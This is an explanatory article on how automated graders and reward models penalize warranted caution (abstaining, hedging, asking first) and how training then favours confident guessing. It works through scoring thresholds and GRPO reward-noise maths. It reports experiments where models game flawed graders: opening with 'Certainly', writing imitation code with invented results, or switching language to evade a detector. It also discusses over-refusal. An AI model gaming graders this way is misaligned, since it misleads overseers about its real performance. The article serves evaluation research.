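# When automated graders penalize cautious behavior and what that selects for

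## What graders do and how they can penalize caution

An automated grader is a procedure that scores an AI system's output without a person reading it. Developers of large language models (LLMs) depend on graders because one benchmark run can yield thousands of answers and a training run yields far more. Most graders check for a correct answer or a finished task, but sometimes a model's best response is to admit that it does not know, qualify its answer, decline a request, or stop and ask before it acts. If a grader gives such a response zero, its scoring favors guessing and pressing on, and anyone who uses those scores to choose or train models favors the same behavior.

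### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is answer matching, which compares the output with a reference answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists its standard weaknesses. Matching the whole string rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and searching for a substring can accept negated answers, since "not Paris" contains "Paris". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a grader in the benchmark CORE-Bench that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

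Software tests grade code by running it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported bugs in open-source projects, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. For agents, meaning models that act through tools, a similar check looks at the state of the environment afterwards, such as whether a flight reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent's closing message claims. An agent's explanation that the request was ambiguous doesn't affect the result of either check.

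An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score responses. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judges, which score one response alone, from pairwise judges, which pick the better of two and may call a tie. A reward model also produces scores, but without written instructions. It is a function R(q, a) that takes a query and an answer and returns one number. Developers fit it to pairs in which one answer was preferred, so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. Its criteria come from that data, and it usually gives no explanation. If the people who supplied the preferences favored confident answers, the reward model will probably score such answers higher, and there will be no rubric that shows this preference.

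A refusal classifier decides only whether the model declined. Crude ones search for stock phrases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects such rules as inadequate for soft refusals, partial help, and compliance that opens with a safety warning, and uses LLM judges from two model families instead. Results from an LLM judge still depend on how its answers are counted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked a judge twice whether each text was a refusal and counted it as one if either reply was yes, which makes a finding of refusal more likely.

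### What people do with the scores

Developers and outside testers report scores on leaderboards and in the documents that accompany a new model. An error in these scores misinforms readers. Developers also use the scores to choose between models, training recipes and safety measures. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers in effect optimize scores throughout a model's development, even when they select data and architectures. A benchmark can therefore shape a model that was never trained on it.

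The most direct use of a grader is in training, where its score is the reward. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent makes four attempts at a task, an LLM judge compares all six pairs of attempts, and the results become the reward. The judge is instructed to penalize refusals of harmless tasks and to favor helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases. If it misjudges a borderline refusal, the error therefore becomes part of the reward that trains the agent.

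### Forms of cautious behavior

Six forms recur in the research.

- Abstention is declining to answer or act because the grounds are insufficient. An owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 mg per kg, and the model replies that it cannot give a dose without the dog's weight. (The question comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a test of whether models recognize unanswerable questions.)
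- A hedge lowers the stated confidence of a claim and leaves the claim alone: "I think the treaty dates from 1648."
- A refusal, in the usual sense, turns down a request because of harm or policy, as when a model will not write a phishing email.
- Asking for information or confirmation hands a decision back to the user. Told to "give Sarah a bonus", an example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, an agent asks which Sarah and how much.
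- Stopping means leaving a task before a step that the agent cannot justify. An agent with orders to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat finds no such seat and leaves the existing booking in place.
- Reporting that a task was not done is the plainest form: a coding agent states that two tests still fail.

Researchers define abstention differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, counts both expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats. But in *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark for agents by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an agent that voices doubt and still carries out the critical action has failed to abstain.

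Empirical evidence supports treating the forms of caution separately. None of the 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) hedged in the refusals that its researchers coded, so how a grader scores hedges may tell us little about how it scores refusals. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed models' internal activations towards either abstaining or refusing. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama 3.1 claimed that no record of such a person exists when pushed towards abstention, and replied that it could not provide the information when pushed towards refusal. The answer is Cleopatra, so both replies were bad despite their cautious form.

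### Warranted and unwarranted caution

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say a pause is warranted when an agent's next action needs information that nobody has supplied, when the agent cannot confirm the state that the action depends on, or when the user has not approved a consequential step. Kirichenko and colleagues give similar categories for questions, such as false premises, missing context and answers that nobody knows.

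Outside such conditions, caution has drawbacks and no benefit to offset them, so a grader is right to penalize it. The XSTest test set pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of the same structure to catch models that refuse safe prompts because they resemble unsafe ones. An agent could score perfectly on hazardous tasks by refusing every task, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call such an agent "broken".

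The wording of an output rarely shows whether its caution is warranted. "I need the employee's ID before I continue" is the right reply when the ID is missing, but it is unnecessary when the user has just typed it. Liu and colleagues therefore build tasks in pairs that share an environment and differ in a single element, such as one named entity in the request or one field in a record, so that the agent should act in one version and abstain in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* passes both with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

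Anthropic recommends the same balance because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." In its example, if a test contains only questions that call for a web search, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

### Penalty by design and penalty by error

Good caution can lose points in two ways.

The scoring rule may give caution no credit. Kalai and colleagues define a binary grader as one that scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under that rule, even a long-shot guess has a better expected score than "I don't know", because the guess might be right. They point out that SWE-bench, which is graded on accuracy, does not distinguish a wrong patch from a response that expresses uncertainty. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian relay the observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's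 credit card. In all these cases, the grader is applying its rule correctly.

A grader can also penalize caution by misapplying a rule that would have credited the output. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge with three verdicts (correct, incorrect, not attempted), and the judge's prompt allows hedging as long as the output contains the full answer and nothing that contradicts it. If such a judge marked "I think it's Canberra" as "not attempted", it would be misapplying its prompt. Errors of some kind are common even when the rule is generous. The judge in AbstentionBench, which only has to recognize abstentions, was 88% accurate on a hand-labeled sample.

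These problems need different remedies. Under binary grading, even a flawless judge gives every "I don't know" a zero, so the rule has to change. But a new rule that rewards abstention does little good if the judge cannot recognize abstentions. The final scores will not show which problem a benchmark has, so someone has to read the rule and compare a sample of verdicts with what it requires.

One borderline case involves a judge that penalized agents for reporting a teammate's error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip together and one had instructions naming the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and the original interpretation was that the error had spread. But the judge was instructed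 to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it gave the same mark to a teammate who believed the error and to one who caught it and wrote that the booking record lists Lisbon while the task says Barcelona.

Rodrigues then had three LLM judges separate values that an output asserted from values it attributed to someone else. On asserted values the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 teammate outputs, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source. The size of the effect is provisional because people have not yet checked those labels and all the outputs come from one experimental setup, but the mechanism is clear enough. The judge followed its prompt, which covered mentions, while the study was meant to measure assertions. I would class that as a grading error because the report would have received credit under the intended rule, but a more capable judge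 with the same prompt would repeat it.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a good output that the grader marks as bad, and a false positive is a bad output that it marks as good. Splitting a grader's verdicts by style can show whether it is harder on cautious outputs than on direct ones. The table shows this split for 100 invented outputs, 20 cautious and 80 direct, whose true quality is known.

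| Style | Good outputs | False negatives | False-negative rate | Bad outputs | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Direct | 50 | 1 | 2% | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| All | 60 | 5 | 8.3% | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |

The false-negative gap is the false-negative rate on good cautious outputs minus the rate on good direct ones:

gap = 4/10 − 1/50 = 40% − 2% = 38 percentage points.

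Yet the grader makes only 8 errors in 100, so a developer who checked only overall agreement would see 92% and investigate no further. Good cautious outputs are a tenth of the sample, so errors on them have little effect on overall agreement. Even if the grader failed all ten, agreement would drop only to 86%.

Ten outputs are also too few for a firm estimate. With 4 errors in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 17% to 69%. Ordinary samples tend to have this problem, which is one reason to add planted cases whose correct verdict the auditor knows in advance.

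Published comparisons with human labels show that automated judges can have high overall agreement with humans while erring mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the judge and humans agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, including some that were factually consistent but underspecified, and wrongly passed 0.9%. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language model safety, reports a judge that labeled 43 of 314 safe responses unsafe because of their surface topic, but only 3 of 186 unsafe responses safe. Neither paper's table separates cautious outputs from direct ones, so neither can be used to calculate the false-negative gap between them. *Skewed Score*, a statistical framework on the UK AI Security Institute's site, can be used to estimate such differences by modeling each score as a function of both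 the grader and properties of the response.

### Credit for caution that has not earned it

Graders also err in favor of caution. The airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, include deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks without looking up a ticket or reading a rule, and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o.

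Sometimes the caution is only in the phrasing, and graders still respond to it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) added an apology to the start of a response, changed nothing else, and asked 11 LLM judges which version was safer. The right verdict was a tie. Nine judges favored the version with the apology by 39 to 97 percentage points, while one, Command R, favored the version without it by 49 points. The effect was much weaker when the judges compared responses from two different models, where an apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a similar error. A model answered a Telugu prompt with step-by-step instructions for an unauthorized deepfake advertising campaign, and the judge accepted the answer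 because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

The false-negative gap does not measure any of this, because it counts only good outputs. If a developer tries to fix the grader in the table by telling it to pass anything that sounds unsure, the gap falls from 38 points to −2 and the grader appears fixed. But the false-positive rate on cautious outputs rises from 10% to 100%, and overall agreement drops from 92% to 87%.

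## The mathematics of guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Binary grading favors guessing over abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states this as a short theorem and shows how a penalty for errors changes the incentive. A revised version, published in *Nature* in 2026, spells out the proof.

### Why abstaining never comes out ahead

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never an optimal response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer (Observation 1).

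A test-taker faces one question with a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. It knows the list, which responses count as abstaining, and that the grader scores every response either 1 or 0. It doesn't know which responses the grader accepts, so it assigns a probability to each possible grader. If the question asks for someone's birthday, one possible grader accepts 7 March, another accepts 8 March, and so on. Every possible grader gives a 1 to at least one response, which must be an actual answer because abstentions always get 0.

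Whichever grader is the real one, some answer on the list earns the point, so the answers' probabilities of earning it add up to at least 1. Because the list is finite, those probabilities can't all be zero. At least one answer therefore has a positive chance of earning the point, and its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining.

The proof doesn't require the test-taker's beliefs to be accurate. According to the 2025 version, web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

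The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score but gives little indication of how much. With *n* answers on the list, the best one has at least a 1/*n* chance of being right, which may be tiny. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of success. Blind guessing would gain a model about 2.7 points over 1,000 such questions, compared with about 250 over 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. A multiple-choice benchmark therefore rewards blind guessing far more than one with open answers, even if both use binary grading.

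The assumption that some answer earns the point can also fail. If a question rests on a false premise and the grader rejects every reply, abstaining scores the same as guessing. If the answer key lists "cannot be determined" as the right choice, abstaining earns the point and Observation 1 does not apply.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, and that the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected score for answering is

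*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−L) = *p*(1 + L) − L.

This is above zero exactly when

*p* > *t*, where *t* = L/(1 + L).

To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its chance of being right, *p*, exceeds *t* and abstain when *p* is below *t*. When *p* = *t*, both choices have the same expected score.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering then has an expected score of *p* and abstaining has a certain score of *t*, so answering is again the better choice when *p* > *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing the result by 1 − *t* converts this scheme to the penalty version. A correct answer stays at 1, an abstention goes from *t* to 0, and an error goes from 0 to −*t*/(1 − *t*), which equals −L.

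This conversion preserves the ranking of models but changes the gaps between their scores. At *t* = 0.9, a difference of 0.5 points per question under the penalty version becomes 0.05 under the reward version, so models that differ a lot in their errors can look nearly tied.

Kalai and colleagues use four penalties. The table's last two columns give the expected score for answering when the model has a 60% or 80% chance of being right.

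| Error penalty L | Threshold *t* (also the equivalent reward for abstaining) | Expected score at *p* = 0.6 | Expected score at *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

L = 0 is ordinary accuracy. L = 1 is the "net score" that Anthropic used in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (The 2025 version pairs *t* = 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

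The threshold rule is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived an optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition and worked out how the error rate falls as the system rejects more. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's classifier abstains when the expected penalty for a prediction exceeds the fixed penalty for rejecting the case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, a prediction has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should abstain when *p* < 1 − *d*, which is the rule above with *t* = 1 − *d*. Kalai and colleagues credit Chow. Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also long deducted marks for wrong answers.

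The rule works only if the model's estimate of *p* is about right. If a model estimates a 90% chance of being right on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it will answer at L = 3, because 90% is above the threshold. It will then lose an average of 0.6 points per question, which it could have avoided by abstaining.

### Two models with the same knowledge

The 2025 version compares a Model A, which signals uncertainty when it should, with a Model B that is otherwise similar but always guesses, and notes that B wins under binary grading. Some invented numbers show when that ranking flips. Give two models the same 100 questions and the same knowledge:

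- On 50 questions, their best answer has a 96% chance of being right.
- On 30, it has a 60% chance.
- On the last 20, it has a 10% chance.

The guesser answers everything and on average gets 68 right and 32 wrong. The abstainer answers only the first 50, for 48 right, 2 wrong and 50 abstentions. The final column adds a model with the same knowledge that has access to L and applies the threshold rule.

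| L | Guesser | Abstainer | Threshold-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 48 | 68 |
| 1 | 36 | 46 | 52 |
| 3 | −28 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 | −220 | 30 | 30 |

Under binary grading, the guesser scores 20 points more than the abstainer, although it knows no more. With a wrong-answer penalty of L = 1, it scores 10 points less than the abstainer. At L = 3 its score is below zero, which is what a model would get by abstaining on every question.

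Only the 50 questions that the abstainer skips affect the ranking, because the models score the same on the rest. The guesser gets 20 of those 50 (40%) right, so the two models tie when the threshold is 0.4 (L = 2/3).

At L = 1, the abstainer skips 30 questions that it has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so it scores 6 points lower than the threshold-follower. Neither fixed policy is best at all four penalties, and the threshold-follower can match or beat both only because it is given L.

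### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. For *t* = 0.75, they tell the model that an abstention counts as 75% correct and that it should abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%. For *t* = 0, they tell it never to abstain. They describe a reward for abstaining rather than a penalty for errors because they think the incentive is easier to understand that way.

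Their main reason for stating the rule is that the right penalty depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, so no single value of L suits both. If a benchmark's designers keep the penalty hidden, the best score may go to whichever model happens to be about as cautious as they intended. Developers would also struggle to agree on the hidden value. They don't need to agree if the rule is stated, because even an arbitrary or random threshold gives every model the same known target.

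Stating the scoring rule also means that caution need not lower a model's accuracy, because a model that normally abstains can guess when the question tells it to, as students do in exams. In the paper's own test, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than the older o4-mini under the usual prompt but more accurate when both were told to guess.

Wu and colleagues had already tried prompts with explicit penalties, as the 2025 version acknowledges. Kalai and colleagues go further by asking for such rubrics in established benchmarks like SWE-bench. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guesses.

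### From score-maximizers to real models

Observation 1 describes the best response for a test-taker that wants the highest score. So far, real models mostly don't behave this way, even when the prompt states the scoring rule. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a policy of always abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure with prompts that set different penalties for errors. On two sets of very hard questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, the models' average scores fell sharply below zero as the penalty grew.

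Small models may barely respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention should have risen or stayed level, but it fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Moon then added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At *t* = 0.75, this raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But even with the line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention had little room left to rise, but in four other models with more room, it changed by at most 3.4 points. Difficulty in estimating *p* is probably not the whole explanation, because the models' choices still hardly depended on the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was right.

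If a model abstains more after a developer adds an open rubric, it may be responding to the size of the penalty or just to the mention of abstaining. The developer has to compare several thresholds to find out which.

These results don't refute the case against binary grading, because that case doesn't depend on models reasoning about scores. A developer who keeps the most accurate of several model versions will tend to keep one that guesses, even if none of the versions could state the scoring rule. Training that rewards only correct answers could have the same effect by reinforcing guesses that turn out to be right.

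But the argument also needs the premise that developers select or train for accuracy strongly enough to outweigh their other aims, which is an empirical claim that no theorem can establish. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they may well know how such decisions are made, but their published evidence mostly concerns which benchmarks the field uses and how those benchmarks treat abstention. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which left most questions in their test unanswered and had lower accuracy than its predecessor as a result. So although the incentive is real, at least one developer has accepted a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

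### Hedges and unstated stakes

The argument treats every response as correct, wrong or an abstention. How "I think it's Canberra" is classified depends on how the grader handles hedges. If the grader scores only the answer, the hedge doesn't affect the score, and a score-maximizer has no reason to drop it. If the grader counts the hedge as an abstention, binary grading gives it zero and the model loses the answer's entire expected score. So Observation 1 predicts guessing but doesn't by itself predict confident wording.

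Kalai and colleagues call the three-way split "deliberately simple". The 2025 version lists hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. It also acknowledges that the scheme ignores how bad an error is, so it penalizes a date wrong by a day as much as one wrong by a century.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a threshold also ignores how a model spreads its uncertainty. In his example, two models each put 40% on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns scores each model by subtracting the probability on wrong options from the probability on the right one, then multiplying the result by one minus the probability on "I don't know". The first model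 scores −0.19 and the second +0.12.

This separates the two, but it requires a probability for every option, which a free-form answer doesn't provide. It also wouldn't make a score-maximizing model's reports any more nuanced. Suppose the model can choose which probabilities to report, and puts a share *k* on "I don't know". If its best answer has a chance *p* of being right, its highest possible expected score is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *k*)². This is largest at *k* = 0 when *p* is above one half and at *k* = 1 when *p* is below one half, so the model should put everything on one answer or everything on abstaining, which is the same rule as L = 1.

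Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely state a threshold. An owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow every stated threshold and still misjudge how careful to be when nobody has stated one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with unstated, context-specific penalties could test that judgment. Someone would then have to decide how bad each error is, which open rubrics were meant to avoid.

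## The mathematics of training on one-sided grading errors

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly, so a grader that marks down cautious outputs tends to make them rarer. How much rarer depends on what triggers the grader's errors and on how common caution was when training began.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

Researchers call the model in training a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible output for a prompt. Much of the recent research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

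1. The policy generates a group of outputs for one prompt.
2. The grader gives each output a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each output's "advantage".
4. An update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

Suppose eight attempts at a hard question produce two right answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". Under binary grading, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and every other reply has −0.58, so the update penalizes an honest abstention as much as an error. If no attempt is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Binary grading therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions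 that at least one attempt answers correctly.

Only differences within a group matter. Taking 0.25 from every cautious output has the same effect as giving 0.25 to every direct one.

### Traits that spread without a reward

A grader can change how often a trait appears even if its rule never mentions the trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an output, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The trait's average level then changes by

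ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*).

(A second term covers traits inside the model whose measurement shifts during training. It is zero for anything that a reader can identify from the output alone.)

For a yes-or-no trait such as containing a hedge, which a share *c* of outputs have, the covariance works out as

Δ*c* = *c*(1 − *c*) × (average ω with the hedge − average ω without it).

So hedging declines whenever hedged outputs gain less probability than the others, whatever the reason. If a model hedges mostly on attempts that turn out wrong, hedges will tend to disappear even under a grader that ignores wording. The factor *c*(1 − *c*) is zero when *c* = 0, so a trait absent from the start cannot spread.

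Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, and each prompt included somebody's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time during training, wrong suggestions had almost no influence on the final model. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two of three did. The covariances accounted for the change in each condition to within 0.016 on average. The equation explains changes between saved versions of a model but does not forecast them.

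### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose that a grader accepts a bad output with probability ρ+ and rejects a good one with probability ρ−. The errors are random if these probabilities depend only on whether the output is good. Good outputs then earn an average of 1 − ρ− and bad ones an average of ρ+, a difference of

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

With a perfect grader the difference is 1, so grading errors multiply the learning signal by J. A false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, for example, leave 60% of the signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that this scaling is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

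Rad and colleagues derive what happens over a whole run. If *b* is the probability of a bad output on some prompt, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

rate of change of *b* = −η × (J/σ) × *b*²(1 − *b*)².

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy produces both good and bad outputs, so the sign of J determines the direction. Bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. The paper's title refers to the positive case, where noise changes the rate of learning but not the final outcome.

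False negatives slow the later part of training. Without them, the probability of a bad output eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as many steps. With any fixed rate of false negatives, it takes ten times as many.

Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at different values of J. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below, though the runs did not all reach the same score. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list scores of 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

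More training won't always close such a gap. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from the starting model, and training then settles at a mixture of good and bad outputs whose proportions depend on J. Models also differ in ways that J does not capture. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

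The same terms apply to binary grading of abstentions. Suppose abstaining is the better response to a question because only one guess in five would be right. The grader rejects every abstention, so ρ− = 1. If a lucky guess counts as a false positive, ρ+ = 0.2 and J = 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. By the equation above, training on this question would eliminate abstention. This may not be harmful on the question itself, since the model may learn the right answer from its lucky guesses. The greater risk is that the model will also guess instead of abstaining on questions it has never seen.

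### Errors that a model can trigger or avoid

J is an average, so it can hide a bias against one style, just as overall agreement can. The invented grader with the 38-point false-negative gap has a J of about 0.84. From that value alone, we would expect training to go almost normally.

Nothing in a policy's output affects random grading errors, so the policy can't learn to cause or avoid them. When errors depend on a feature of the output, the policy can learn to include or omit that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* and point out that their rates change during training as the policy changes.

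Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Their grader had the correct answer to every question, and they introduced one kind of grading error at a time. The table shows the percentage of attempts that each trained model got right on new questions. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
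|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain LaTeX bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the bracket | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
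| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped producing whatever the grader rejected. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100% but soon fell, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

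Systematic false positives did more damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word, and their reasoning stayed mostly correct. But once almost every output earned full reward, the groups contained no reward differences to learn from, and progress stalled. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy collapsed.

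To explain the contrast, Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They took the outputs that contained the trigger before training and averaged the advantages that a perfect grader would have given them. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger were worse than average. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show that the phrase's initial frequency matters too:

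| Phrase that earns full reward | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The top two phrases came with equally poor answers, but only the common one left the model repeating its prompt over and over. The model that could have exploited "let me verify" learned to give correct answers without it. Phrases associated with good answers spread even when they were rare, and learning then stalled at a middling level.

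Average error rates are therefore a poor predictor of training results. The grader that rejected English was wrong about almost every right answer at first but caused only a delay. In another test, Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses to accept them only above or only below the right answer. This lowered its initial false-positive rate, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

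These errors were artificial, and real ones can be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with either the original tests of the MBPP benchmark, about three per task, or a replacement set of about a hundred per task. In the main model, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false positives were genuinely wrong programs. But accuracy on held-out tasks was just 0.20 points lower than with the larger set. The false positives did not become more common over 400 steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. This suggests that training preserved some existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Longer runs or larger models might behave differently.

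### From false positives to penalties on caution

Most of the striking results above concern false positives, and the systematic false negatives involved formatting and language. Applying these results to graders that penalize caution is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a group-relative update responds in the same way to any feature that lowers the reward.

But the mild results for false negatives are less reassuring than they seem, because Egashira and colleagues measured success by whether the model's math answers were correct. Dropping a bracket or switching out of English didn't lower that score. If a developer measured only accuracy, a model that stopped saying "I'm not certain" to satisfy a biased grader would also seem to have suffered only a delay. These experiments suggest that models readily drop what a grader rejects, which is the concern when the grader rejects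 warranted caution.

The damage should still be smaller than with "python" if the grader is otherwise accurate, because an output must still be good to earn the reward. Training would then mostly replace good cautious outputs with good direct ones. But when abstaining is the only good response, as with a question that has no answer, there is no good direct output to replace it, and training will favor invented answers if the grader sometimes accepts them.

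The direction of the errors also affects which remedy makes sense. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He et al., 2026) studies graders whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. On the coding benchmark CodeContests, 20.7% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were wrong, as was every program that failed them. Xu and colleagues therefore update the model only on rejected outputs. Across five benchmarks, this raised the average share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under GRPO. If a grader instead errs by rejecting cautious outputs, the same method would train the model on those errors.

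### An illustration of how a small bias compounds

According to Gupta and Joshi, there is still no theory of how group-relative training responds to errors that a policy can exploit. A simpler objective gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose a policy produces only good outputs, half of them cautious. The grader wrongly rejects 30% of the cautious outputs and 5% of the direct ones. The average reward is then 0.70 for cautious outputs and 0.95 for direct ones, a gap of 0.25.

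Let training maximize the reward minus a KL penalty with strength β. If π0 is the starting policy and *r* is an output's expected reward, the best policy is

π* ∝ π0 · exp(*r*/β).

Dividing the probability of a cautious output by that of a direct one removes the unknown constant:

new odds of caution = old odds × exp(−0.25/β).

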